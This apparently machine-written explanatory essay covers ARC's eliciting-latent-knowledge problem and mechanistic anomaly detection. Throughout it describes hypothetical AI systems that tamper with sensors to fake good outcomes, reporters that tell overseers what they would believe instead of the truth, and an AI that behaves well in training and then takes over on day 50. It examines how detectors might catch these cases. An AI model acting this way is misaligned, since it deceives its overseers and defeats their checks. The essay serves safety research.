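# Anomaly detection in place of translation: judging an AI's hidden knowledge without mapping its concepts onto ours

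## Why it is hard to make a model report what it knows in human terms

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its ordinary output does not show. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, named the problem in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). The natural approach is translation, in which a person or a trained component finds where the model represents a fact and puts it into words that people understand. That becomes hard if the model's concepts match none of ours. ARC later proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way around this difficulty. It checks only whether the model is producing an output by the internal mechanism that usually produces it. How far this removes the need for human concepts depends on what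 the translation had to do and on why nobody has found a reliable way to train it.

### The vault and the camera

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a camera and a large array of actuators, machinery that can work together in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the room through the camera but does not know how to run the actuators, and so builds an AI system to run them. At its core is a *predictor*, a learned model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The predictor only forecasts video, so a separate model rates the forecasts, having learned to imitate people's judgments of whether the outcomes look good. A search procedure goes through many action sequences and executes the one with the best-looking forecast.

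A person can follow some of those action sequences, but many are far too complicated. A complicated one may swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The forecast then looks excellent, and the search selects the plan just as it would a good one. Extra cameras help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues decline to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan may defeat whatever sensors there are, and partly because they think it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

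They are hopeful because the predictor got the video right. If the camera will show a diamond only because the plan puts a fake in its place, then an accurate forecast has to depend on the fake at some step. They don't define knowledge, but they list signs of it. By one of the more concrete signs, a model knows a fact when some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. By this test, the predictor would know about the tampering. A truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would then be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

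### Two reporters with the same score

The *reporter* is the component meant to give this answer. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers cannot train it directly on the cases that matter, because people do not know the right answers in those cases, but they can train it on easy ones. For example, they can let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and spot any attempt at tampering. People then answer questions about what happened, and developers train the reporter to give the same answers. The hope is that it will keep answering truthfully where people can no longer check. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on.

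To show how it could fail, they suppose that both the predictor and the human labeller reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it, and together the rules fix a probability for every combination of values. To reason with the net, one sets the observed nodes and works out the probabilities of the rest. In the vault example, the predictor sets the nodes for the early footage and the actions, then works out the later footage. The human labeller has seen the later footage as well. She sets the nodes for all three in her own, different net, works out the rest, and reads the answer off the nodes the question concerns.

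The report acknowledges that real neural networks are messier than this. Its method is a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and another looks for a plausible world in which it fails. One such world is enough to reject the strategy, so the arguments below show that training could go wrong without estimating how often it would.

The desired reporter is the *direct translator*, which converts the values the predictor has inferred for its own nodes into values for the human's nodes. Suppose the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The translator can then use a short loop that searches the positions for the diamond, checks which human option covers the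 position where it is found, and sets the human node to that option. If the diamond has left in a robber's pack, the translator sets the node to "inside a robber's pack", regardless of what the camera shows.

A *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor's state and draws the inferences a human would draw from them. Its output is what a person would believe after watching the video.

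People understood the training cases correctly, so what a person would believe matches what the predictor's state implies, and the two reporters give the same answers. Both therefore get the same loss, the error score that training reduces, and nothing in the data steers gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss) towards one over the other. Labelling mistakes would favour the simulator, which would reproduce them, while the translator would be penalised for correct answers. Christiano and colleagues set such mistakes aside because the problem arises even without them. The reporters' answers differ only after training. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's write-up of a contest it held in early 2022, contrasts two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it.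 Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the simulator answers "yes" for both worlds, while the translator answers "yes" for the first and "no" for the second.

Christiano had put the same contrast into symbols in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Write s for a history of the world in human terms and s′ for a history in the AI's terms. P and P′ are the probabilities that the human and the AI assign to such histories, O and O′ give the observations that each history would produce, and c is the map that turns an s′ into an s. Given observations ω, there are two ways to answer a question q:

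- IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))
- HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The intended procedure works out what happened in the AI's terms and then uses the map c to translate that into human terms. The human procedure goes straight from the observations to a history in human terms, without using c. In the post's example, the question is whether there is a cat in the room. The map c takes a real cat to a real cat and a hacked camera to a hacked camera. If we instead generate a video from the AI's history and ask what a human would infer from it, the answer is a real cat in both cases.

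### When the best model has no diamond in it

Richer training data can rule out some bad reporters, but not all of them. Suppose a person operates the vault and tries to fool other people, and the reporter is trained on the operator's account of what happened. A reporter that imitates an onlooker now gets some answers wrong. Christiano and colleagues describe another bad reporter that gets them right, because it does the best inference it can with human concepts and so checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of. It fails only when a plan exploits something missing from people's understanding of the world. Their example is an attack that corrupts the vault's memory chips through a physical effect unknown to people.

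AI assistants could help people learn such things, but gradient descent may still learn them more efficiently than people can through explanations. The report compares a future successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why proteins fold as they do, and expects the explaining model to take far more resources to train. As a last resort, people could give up their own net and adopt whichever one predicts best. In the worst case, that net has no nodes for "diamond" or "robber", so people could use it to make excellent forecasts but couldn't use it to label anything except the footage itself.

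An *ontology mismatch* occurs when a person and a model represent the world with different basic concepts. In the standard examples, people think in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of atoms, or people use the standard model of physics and the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues use these examples because they are simple and consistent, but consider them unlikely. The AI's concepts can also be higher-level than ours, as when it makes long-range forecasts from principles about memes and sociology without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about mismatches too messy for the AI's concepts to count as higher- or lower-level than ours, or even as abstractions a person would recognise. They had no worked example of this and pointed instead to the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some internal structures but not a great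 many others. They also left open the possibility that such models mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet, so this part of the case is a concern about what training may produce and has not been shown in existing models.

*Ontology identification* is the task of finding which parts of a model's internal representation correspond to which human concepts. The ELK report treats it as a special case of ELK, in which the predictor does inference in some probabilistic model that corresponds to the human one and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, presents this mapping as the core difficulty under discussion. The report itself leaves open whether the mapping makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining problem, because a predictor might also contain learning or planning processes of its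 own.

It is unclear whether a correct correspondence between the predictor's concepts and ours exists. The ELK report acknowledges that it has no general account of what the translating functions should be, or of why any should exist. It suggests that both nets predict well because both match reality, so a translation between them should go through reality. *Core assumptions of ELK*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the problem allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien but assumes that it knows about the diamond, so the diamond must in some sense be a concept for both the predictor and the person. Without that overlap, the post argues, there may be no difference between a translator and a simulator that a person would find natural, in which case the problem has no solution. That seems right, but the overlap required is small. A predictor can track the diamond through thousands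 of interacting variables, none of which means "diamond" by itself, and the correspondence then exists but is very long to write down.

### Why a preference for simple reporters does not help

The length matters because, if two reporters fit the data equally well, one can make training favor the simpler one by adding a penalty for complexity to the loss. This seems at first to favor the translator, which needs only a recipe for locating each concept in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain the entire human model, including the relations among its concepts and a procedure for inference.

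Christiano and colleagues respond that a penalty on the reporter's size can fail when the predictor is bigger. The simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human net, but the translator can grow as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, and they see no obvious limit on that distance. Suppose the predictor represents the world as low-level physics and the reporter has to say how many people are in a room. Each layer of description between the two, such as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields, may lengthen the procedure for identifying a person. At some point that procedure is longer than a complete description of human reasoning, and the penalty selects the simulator. Restricting the reporter to a single narrow type of question only postpones that point.

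Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules according to how many of their neighbours are alive, provides an example. An imaginary predictor represents every cell, while imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and reason about objects that sit still, flicker or drift diagonally. A translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. A simulator has to store only how the objects behave, which is expected to make its length grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the translator can be longer than the simulator.

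The sources themselves raise doubts about how strong this argument is. The layers-of-physics case was presented as unrealistic and unable to continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* argues that the human answer may be simpler, but admits that this argument feels shaky. Penalising computation time looks more promising, since a translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. One objection is that inference in the human net may take so little computation on the training questions that training still favours the simulator, but this does not rule out a cleverly built dataset that would favour the translator.

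The contest brought in 197 proposals, many of which fail if a simulator is much simpler or faster than a translator. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since a simulator's answers depend only on the video. In response, the Alignment Research Center described a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds a person would think compatible with the video. Its answers vary a lot with the predictor's state but carry no information about the diamond.

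In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised the tie between reporters as a theorem. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so feedback during training cannot depend on it directly. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training could still often produce honest systems. The theorem also leaves room for methods that examine how a system computes its answers, and ARC's penalties were attempts at such methods.

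Researchers who look inside a network still need to know what they are looking for. If a single neuron tracked the diamond, a researcher could find it and read it. In the hard cases, the procedure for finding "diamond" in the network may be more complex than the network itself. Christiano and colleagues warn that in those cases a reporter can easily make up the structure that the researchers hope to find.

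## The weaker goal: questions humans already understand

In an appendix to the ELK report, ARC limits the problem to *narrow elicitation*, which means getting answers to questions that already make sense to people and whose right answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. One such question is "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The definition excludes "How good are the consequences of this plan?" because a person who knew all the facts might still have to work out what counts as good. ARC therefore does not ask for a translation of everything the predictor knows.

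### Which questions count

The standard for an answer is also modest, since a model fails only if it gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues judge this case by case, and they count a case against a training method only if the question is plainly about something real, with observable effects that people roughly understand, and the right and wrong answers are far apart.

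The weaker goal leaves out disputes about definitions, concepts that we would first have to learn from the model, and moral questions such as whether an alien form of life matters. It also leaves out important events so far beyond human understanding that people cannot ask about them. The model's answers may describe such events as chance.

The subject of a question has to be familiar to humans, even if the causes at work are not. In the discussion below the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, co-author Ajeya Cotra imagines a robber who steals the diamond and hacks the camera with technology too complicated to explain to the owner. The question about the diamond still qualifies, because the owner understands what it means for the diamond to be gone. Mark Xu, another co-author, wants correct answers about the diamond "no matter how alien the world gets". He describes the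 right answer as roughly the one people would give if their sensors were working as intended.

In the same discussion, Ramana Kumar doubted that a fact can be unambiguous if people might be unable to detect it with any observations. ARC replied that such cases are easy to construct. We can imagine a toy universe that we understand completely and check whether it contains the features that normally give rise to beliefs about diamonds, even if nobody living in it could find out. This seems right for diamonds, but it does not settle where ambiguity begins. ARC admitted that it had no precise definition of ambiguity, but said it did not yet need one because the methods it had examined all failed in clear cases.

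Even answers to questions humans already understand are still hard to get. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks that people cannot supervise, and none performed reliably well on three realistic challenges.

### What lies behind "humans look safe"

Suppose a powerful AI is running things, and the people on camera look safe and seem to have the lives they want. Most of us would assume a simple causal story: the AI met people's needs, they went on living normally, and working sensors recorded it. Christiano and colleagues want to know whether that story is true, and they list other histories that would produce the same footage:

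- The data in the record does not come from the camera.
- The camera's photodetectors have failed.
- The camera works, but it is pointing at a moving picture of a person.
- There are human-shaped objects in front of the camera, but they are automata.
- There are real people in front of the camera, but they are actors trained to look happy.
- The original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

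The list ranges from the recording to what happens inside people's heads, so better cameras would help with only part of it. In every case, though, things look normal only because someone did extra work to make them look that way. A fabricated video could show almost anything, and it will show people going about their business only if whoever made it took great care. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how specific the pattern is even for a diamond. An image of a diamond is a complicated arrangement of millions of pixels, several cameras have to agree from different angles, and the diamond has to keep the same position and appearance over time.

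Christiano and colleagues then concede that the system does not have to describe what happened in the abnormal case, which matters a great deal for anomaly detection. If someone kidnapped a man and put a double in his place, the true account may involve technology that nobody would recognise, so they would accept "it just happened by chance" as the system's answer. They would not accept the answer that he is the same man as yesterday and looks the same because people don't change much in a day.

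That makes the task look much smaller. People already understand the normal story in their own concepts, and only need to learn whether it holds this time. A full translator would have to explain the kidnapping, the double and the unfamiliar technology in human terms. A detector could flag cases where the usual story fails without putting any of those things into words. A flag would be enough to reject a plan, but not to work out what to do next.

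A detector meets the narrow goal only if what it classifies as normal matches what we consider normal in the cases that matter. People describe what normally happens in terms of cameras, bodies and diamonds, but a detector that inspects the predictor can use only the predictor's computation. The border cases in the appendix give some idea of how closely the detector's classifications would have to match ours.

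### Bob's neurons, the chair and the miasma

Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". Unknown to her, tiny machines in his brain caused this answer by altering the electrical field around a neuron. Narrow elicitation does not require the system to mention the machines, and "randomness" is an acceptable explanation of Bob's choice. Alice never had any other explanation for "7", and she doesn't understand how the machines work, just as she doesn't understand the detailed chemistry of neurons.

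Now Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time she can explain his answer: he knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. Her explanation corresponds to a real process in Bob's brain, the usual one by which he recalls and reports facts, even though she couldn't say how it works. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes "Paris" and makes him say it, then it is unambiguously wrong to say he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school.

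Both cases involve machines in Bob's head, but in only one did Alice have an explanation of his behaviour that the machines could break. So a system can meet the narrow standard without reporting a brain full of tiny machines, as long as the machines leave intact the parts of Bob's behaviour that people can explain. Christiano and colleagues accept this and hope to deal with the danger in another way.

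The chair case is about identity over time. An AI describes the world as fundamental fields that change constantly, while its overseers think of solid objects that stay the same. Someone asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI's description may contain no lasting object for "the same chair" to refer to, but it should still answer "yes", because she uses sameness to explain why the chair looks practically identical at 7:05 and 7:06.

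If someone secretly swapped the chair for a matching one at 7:05, it would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. If they replaced it one tiny piece at a time, philosophers could argue about whether it is still the same chair, but the claim that nothing happened would be just as wrong. Similarly, the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank over the years, keeps its appearance because people choose similar planks. ARC cares about whether the system can tell that reason for the resemblance apart from others, more than about whether the ship is still the same one.

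Miasma is a harder case because the human theory is false. Suppose the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. The AI does not have to teach them about germs, and Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake about miasma as a failure, because the human theory is too poor to support unambiguous statements. They would still like the AI to say that miasma was present if ten people fall ill after a party and the overseers can explain such a cluster only by miasma. Something real produces these clusters, and the overseers' word refers to it. But if a bioterrorist poisons everyone on the guest list, the AI should not attribute the illnesses to miasma, because his plan only happens to produce the same pattern.

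In all three cases the test is whether the usual cause was at work, whatever words people use for it. That favours a detector, which could in principle recognise the usual cause of flu without settling what "miasma" means. The test also leaves open whether miasma ever existed. Someone who learned about viruses might reasonably say it never did, and the facts about viruses would not prove her wrong.

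### Leaving the hard questions for later

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to make a powerful AI safe, even though it cannot tell us whether a distant future is good. They compare a good future to the diamond in the vault. If AI systems can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the question of what they ultimately want to their future selves. They also argue that if things are going well, nobody should need to settle borderline cases about whether people are alive, healthy or happy, because something has already gone wrong once that is unclear.

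An answer in the forum thread *how is arc planning to use elk* describes ELK's immediate use. ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions they propose, with ELK giving overseers facts that the model knows but they don't. Long-term consequences need a more elaborate approach, and the appendix sketches a chain of delegation for them.

A person uses ELK to compare versions of herself one day ahead, one for each action the AI might take, such as locking the door tonight or not locking it. She asks what happens to each version. If one ate and another missed a meal, she will probably prefer the one who ate. She delegates to the version whose judgment she would most trust, called H₁. H₁ then picks H₂ from the same range of possible worlds, H₂ picks H₃, and so on for a long time. The present person can answer directly, but the AI has to predict what all the later ones would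 say. It then chooses an action according to how much it predicts the last delegate would like the result.

Each person in the chain only has to judge what happened to someone and whether she trusts that person to choose well. Later delegates have had time to learn about alien minds and whatever else the present person could not judge. The AI has to keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf, and let them use that influence once they have worked out what they want. It does not need to predict the delegates' opinions in detail.

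This procedure depends on several assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be easy enough that an AI can do it while pursuing complex plans for gaining resources. People must be willing to live with AI systems that do the basics and otherwise wait. Both the AI's reasoning and the people's must be at least as good as the reasoning in the ELK report. The procedure also relies on conditional questions, such as what someone would answer next week if the AI did one thing now and another later. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it is reasonable to ask a model such questions.

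Small errors could also add up along the chain. They reply that people already run this risk without AI, since what we do today shapes who we are tomorrow. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the chain need not be worse than ordinary life, and they say themselves that it is not at all clear whether it leads somewhere good. A respondent in *how is arc planning to use elk* says that the more an ambitious version of ELK does to inform people properly, the simpler the rest of the system can be. Narrow elicitation does less to inform people, so the system has to rely more on arrangements such as the chain.

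### Manipulation that uses ordinary means

A person can check that she ate today and that nobody shot her, but she may not notice that someone has changed what she will want in five years. In the appendix's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. She could look back over her thinking and find nothing wrong. Narrow elicitation will not reveal the manipulation either, because it cannot distinguish a clever plan that works in ways people don't understand from random noise.

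Christiano and colleagues propose using the rarity of such outcomes. Before watching, the person has no strong preference among the many advertisements she might see. After nearly any other advertisement, she would think that a world of paperclips would be bad. So the AI can average over worlds that look equally good to her now, and give little weight to the one where she reaches a strange conclusion. This doesn't require anyone to understand the advertisement or know that it was manipulative.

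Their own counterexample is a slightly different atmosphere that would make people lose their minds, too slowly for an observer to notice. If the AI averages over many atmospheres, the normal one looks like the exception and madness looks like the typical result of careful thought. The AI therefore has to give special weight to conditions like those people have lived in so far. This is sensible, but it means the AI needs some idea of what people depend on to think well, and the narrow questions do not provide one.

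### Worlds in which the questions stop making sense

Because the vault's search selects for high ratings, any weakness in the ratings will tend to affect the plan it picks. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Charlie Steiner applied this worry to narrow questions. What counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model diamonds. If we treat sameness as a fact about the diamond alone, he argued, we will get into trouble as soon as anything pushes towards cases where the details of the human model matter. He objected to assuming that people are competent to judge every case of interest until something goes wrong, but not to a method limited to judgments they are basically competent to make.

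An ARC reply elsewhere in that discussion gives a reason to expect this kind of pressure. As tasks grow more sophisticated, real goals become harder to achieve, while tampering with the sensors stays about as hard. Making the question unclear might be another easy way to get a good rating. For example, a plan might replace people with machinery, piece by piece, until nobody could say whether the results are living people. "Are they alive?" would then have no unambiguous answer, so a reporter that answers "yes" would not violate the narrow standard, and the search may choose the plan because of that answer.

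ARC responds that confusion should itself count against a plan. Xu says that narrow questions are meant to give AI systems an incentive to keep people's immediate surroundings understandable while they deliberate. I have no objection to that aim, but an overseer has to recognise a confusing plan before she can reject it, and the narrow standard does not constrain what the reporter says in those cases.

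A better question, as the chair example shows, is how things came to look the way they do. Even if nobody can say whether the replaced people are alive, it is plainly false that they look well because they carried on living as usual. In its cases about a strawberry on a plate, ARC applies the same approach further back in time. This question catches many plans that make the simpler one unclear. It does not catch the paperclip advertisement, where a person watches something, thinks about it and changes her mind, all of which are familiar steps. For that case, ARC has to rely on averaging over possible worlds.

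### A clear question with a wrong answer

Clear questions can also get wrong answers. *Is ELK enough?*, a forum post based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes plans in which the AI tampers with every sensor and feeds in the data that would have appeared if it had done nothing. The real diamond then no longer affects the footage. A "lazy" predictor could stop tracking it and use the same internal variable for the simulated diamond, which behaves as the real one would have. A perfect translator would read that variable and report that the diamond is in the vault, even if a thief had taken it.

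The predictor still has to register the moment of tampering, because it can reuse the variable only if the sensors will never show the real room again. Asking "Have the sensors been tampered with?" should therefore expose the plan. The post then considers a plan that builds a second AI, smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot determine what this AI will do, only that the footage will look normal whatever it does. The question about tampering may then fail too, so the overseer has to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. The post warns that there may be many more cases like these, each needing a question that nobody thought to ask, though it doesn't claim that lazy predictors are likely.

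A commenter objected that an AI cannot betray anyone using facts it does not know. The post's author answered that the predictor and the planner may be separate systems, so the planner could exploit something the predictor never worked out. If the two share most of their computation, a reporter could read what the planner knows, and the author agreed that the examples would not really apply in that case. He saw the result as a limit on ELK without access to the planner.

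An overseer who asks why the footage looks normal, rather than where the diamond is, doesn't have to guess the trick in advance. In both plans, the honest answer differs from the usual one at an early step, when the sensors start receiving false data or the new AI is created. The check has to cover that step. If it covers only how the predictor handles the diamond afterwards, it will show the same variable being used in the same way as before.

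## How asking for the usual reason removes the translator

Checking how the footage came about appears near the end of the ELK report, among the approaches that Christiano and colleagues still had hopes for. ARC later called one of these, examining the "reasons" for consistency, its top candidate. A reporter is consistent if its answers fit together as people expect. For example, if the diamond is in the room at minute 10, it is probably still there at minute 11. The direct translator and the human simulator can both be consistent, but for different reasons. A good predictor must contain some structure that keeps the diamond in place from one minute to the next. The translator's answers are consistent because they expose that structure, while the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story behind the footage.

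A reason here means a way of verifying that a pattern holds. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check the results. A better reason might be that one neuron represents the diamond at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a large weight connects them. Christiano and colleagues hoped to train each reporter together with the reason for its consistency, and to prefer reporters whose consistency came from the predictor. They admitted that they could not yet say what a reason was. Their plan also still needed a reporter to find the diamond in the predictor's internal state.

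Over the following year, ARC moved almost all of its work to this approach. It also began trying to explain why the predictor's own forecasts fit together, instead of why a reporter's answers do. The forecasts show the same diamond from every angle and at every moment, and anyone can see this pattern without a reporter.

### The question in symbols

ARC starts with a function f: X → ℝ that runs the AI model on an input and returns a number measuring some visible property of the output. In the vault example, f could take a plan and return how strongly the forecast footage looks like an undisturbed diamond. On the trusted dataset D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain f's variation on D, and how much comes from new reasons.

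Suppose f averages 2 on D and equals 10 on x*, a difference of 8. If the usual mechanisms account for 7.5 of it, the output is unusually large but came about in the usual way. If they account for only 0.5, something else produced nearly all of the difference, and the detector should flag the input.

In ordinary anomaly detection, the thing checked is the product. Mark Xu gave an example in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan: a factory measures its widgets and discards any that are too far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks how f processed the input, so it can pass a strange input and flag one that looks normal. If a model learned to add in training and is then given larger numbers than any it was trained on, Xu would not want them flagged as long as the model adds them with the same algorithm.

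Xu considers a chain of the policy that proposes a plan, the predictor that forecasts the footage, and an image classifier that checks it for a diamond. If f includes the policy, the detector may flag a plan because the AI thought it up in an unfamiliar way. He therefore suggests leaving the policy out of f, so that the detector checks only why the plan's forecast looks good.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives the task a more practical form. A defender receives a trained network without knowing its training method or data. She also has a trusted set of inputs and outputs, which defines normal behaviour. The method judges whether two inputs engage the same mechanism without needing to name any concept. It uses influence functions, which measure how far the model's behaviour on both inputs depends on the same parameters.

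| | Reporter | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language | The predictor's computation on D and on x* |
| Output | An answer in human terms | An estimate of how far the usual mechanisms account for the good-looking forecast |
| Labels from people | Correct answers to many questions about many situations | A single claim about D as a whole: appearances match reality here |
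| What someone must find in the predictor | The parts that represent each human concept | The mechanisms behind one pattern in the forecasts |
| Who must understand the predictor's concepts | The reporter, which has to convert them into ours | Nobody, if the argument below is right |

### Five premises

The argument for the detector needs all of the following to be true:

1. On the trusted set, the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because its computation tracks a real diamond in the room.
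2. If the diamond is gone and the camera still shows one, the forecast comes about by a different mechanism.
3. An explanation of the usual mechanism can be good enough for this purpose without telling people what any part of it means.
4. An algorithm can find such an explanation in a large network.
5. An algorithm can tell whether the explanation covers a new input.

It would follow that a detector can reject theft and tampering even if no person or trained component has matched the predictor's concepts with ours. The first two premises link the mechanism behind a prediction to whether the diamond is actually in the vault. Without them, a detector could correctly identify every unusual mechanism and still not help guard the vault.

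### Could a detector repeat the human simulator's mistake?

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of a wider failure, in which the reporter learns to reason on its own instead of looking at the predictor. A detector does not learn from people's answers to questions, so those answers cannot cause this failure, but the explanation still could.

The image classifier in Xu's chain is a simple human simulator, because it judges the footage roughly as a person watching it would. When someone tampers with the camera, the classifier still labels diamond-like pixels "diamond", just as it usually does. A detector whose explanation covered only this stage would accept every convincing forgery. Xu includes the predictor in f, so the explanation also has to cover where the pixels came from. He asks whether a person who sees a diamond in the footage would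 be seeing it for the usual reason. A human simulator inside f then does no harm, because its verdict is what needs explaining.

The explanation must therefore reach back to the predictor's computation about the room, and the predictor must have one. A predictor that forecast each frame by copying the one before would have no such computation. Its rule would work just as well with a fake on the pedestal, so a detector would find nothing unusual. It would forecast badly whenever something moved, which is a reason to expect a good predictor to do more than copy. But ARC acknowledges that a messy network may have a thousand heuristics for why images stay the same, and some of them could be little better than copying. The trusted set must also be nearly free of convincing fakes, or the detector will count the mechanisms behind them as usual, and choosing such a set is a separate problem.

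Filan raised a harder case. Suppose an AI works through the same plan every day, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Training ends on day 40. On day 50 the AI is still following that plan, so it is unclear whether anything about its reasoning is new. Xu replied that any argument for why the AI behaved well in training has to include the step that the day was always before 50. That step is false on day 50, so the argument no longer applies. The detector can flag this without working out what the AI is about to do.

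Xu's reply depends on how detailed the explanation is. "The AI is doing what serves its goals" is true on both day 40 and day 50, so a detector relying on it would miss the change. A more detailed explanation catches the change, but Xu acknowledged that it also causes false alarms, because harmless facts such as the calendar year may stay constant throughout training too.

### What the robber has to do differently

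To illustrate the second premise, ARC supposes that the predictor models the room physically. The usual explanation is then that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and that light reflects off it into the camera. The arrangement hardly changes between frames, so the light hardly changes either, and the image stays the same. ARC describes three thefts that would leave the image undisturbed:

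- The robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The atoms in front of the camera are now in a different arrangement, so their stability cannot explain the steady image. It is steady because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made an object that reflects light in nearly the same way.
- The robber tampers with the camera. The camera no longer captures light from the diamond, so the arrangement of its atoms has nothing to do with the image.
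- The robber leaves a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. The camera works and the arrangement is the same as before. Normally, though, the atoms stay in place because they sit in a deep potential well, which means that small disturbances do not supply enough energy to move them. Here there was an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement survived only because someone planned it that way.

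The replica shows how far back an explanation may have to go. "The atoms are in the same places" is also true of the replica, so the explanation fails for it only if it includes why atoms normally stay in their places.

The result also depends on the predictor. ARC mentions that a very simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume their properties are stable over time. Its model would have no potential wells. Whether it distinguished the diamond from the replica would depend on how it keeps track of objects. The other two thefts should be easier to catch, since an accurate forecast must depend on the fake or the tampering at some step.

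ARC adds that if a robber's action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it seems plausible to define that action as "not stealing the diamond". This protects the premise from counterexamples but makes it partly a matter of definition. The approach then depends on whether the mechanism the detector treats as normal is the one people care about. An owner who ends up with an atom-perfect replica has lost little. But if a double replaces a kidnapped man, the detector has to flag the swap, even if the double is very good. ARC expects cases about people to be similar but does not work through one in the post.

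### An explanation with the labels removed

Suppose researchers study the predictor only on inputs without tampering. They draw a diagram of the parts that produce the forecast and label them "state of the room", "light" and "image". Other parts never seem to matter on these inputs, so the researchers leave them blank. On a normal input, they can work out every value in the diagram from the values that feed into it. If someone puts a screen in front of the camera, they can no longer do this, because one of the blank parts now affects the forecast. The researchers can see that happen without knowing that the part represents screens. They could run the same check with all the labels erased, because it uses only the connections.

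Mechanistic anomaly detection in this form is close to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, but it does not require people to understand the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists it among the monitoring uses of interpretability, as a way to flag actions a model takes for abnormal reasons even when nobody has a satisfactory description of the model's parts. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding an explanation humans can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. An explanation with billions of parameters would be useless to a human reader, but a computer could still compare a new input with it.

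The network still has to be divided into the right parts. If one part handles both screens and ordinary light, the diagram has no blank part for the screen to activate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies dividing the network correctly as the area where anomaly detection most needs progress. Current methods based on sparse dictionary learning break a network's activity into features and show which features are active, but they don't show which mechanisms are active, because the network's parameters implement those.

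How much work this saves is debatable. ARC gives a simplified case in which one neuron fires when the model believes there is a person in front of the camera, and this causes a face to appear in the forecast. Finding that neuron is the hard part of explaining the faces. Anyone who found it would also have most of what a translator needs, and ARC accepts that its plan requires progress on some of the same core problems as interpretability. The detector saves only the final step, deciding that this neuron is what people mean by "a person in front of the camera". That step is trivial when a single neuron tracks people but much harder when the concept is spread over thousands of variables, which is what made the direct translator so hard to train.

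### Many mappings fit the same answers

That final step is hard because too many mappings can fit the same answers. Suppose people have answered many questions about whether the diamond is on the pedestal. A reporter could match all their answers by tying the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the diamond, to the weight on the pedestal, or to a complicated function of many variables that happens to take the right value in every training case. As with the human simulator, more data may not rule out the wrong mappings.

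In first-order logic, any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation. If the language has countably many symbols, as ordinary ones do, the objects in that interpretation can all be numbers. A list of true sentences about diamonds therefore does not determine what "diamond" refers to.

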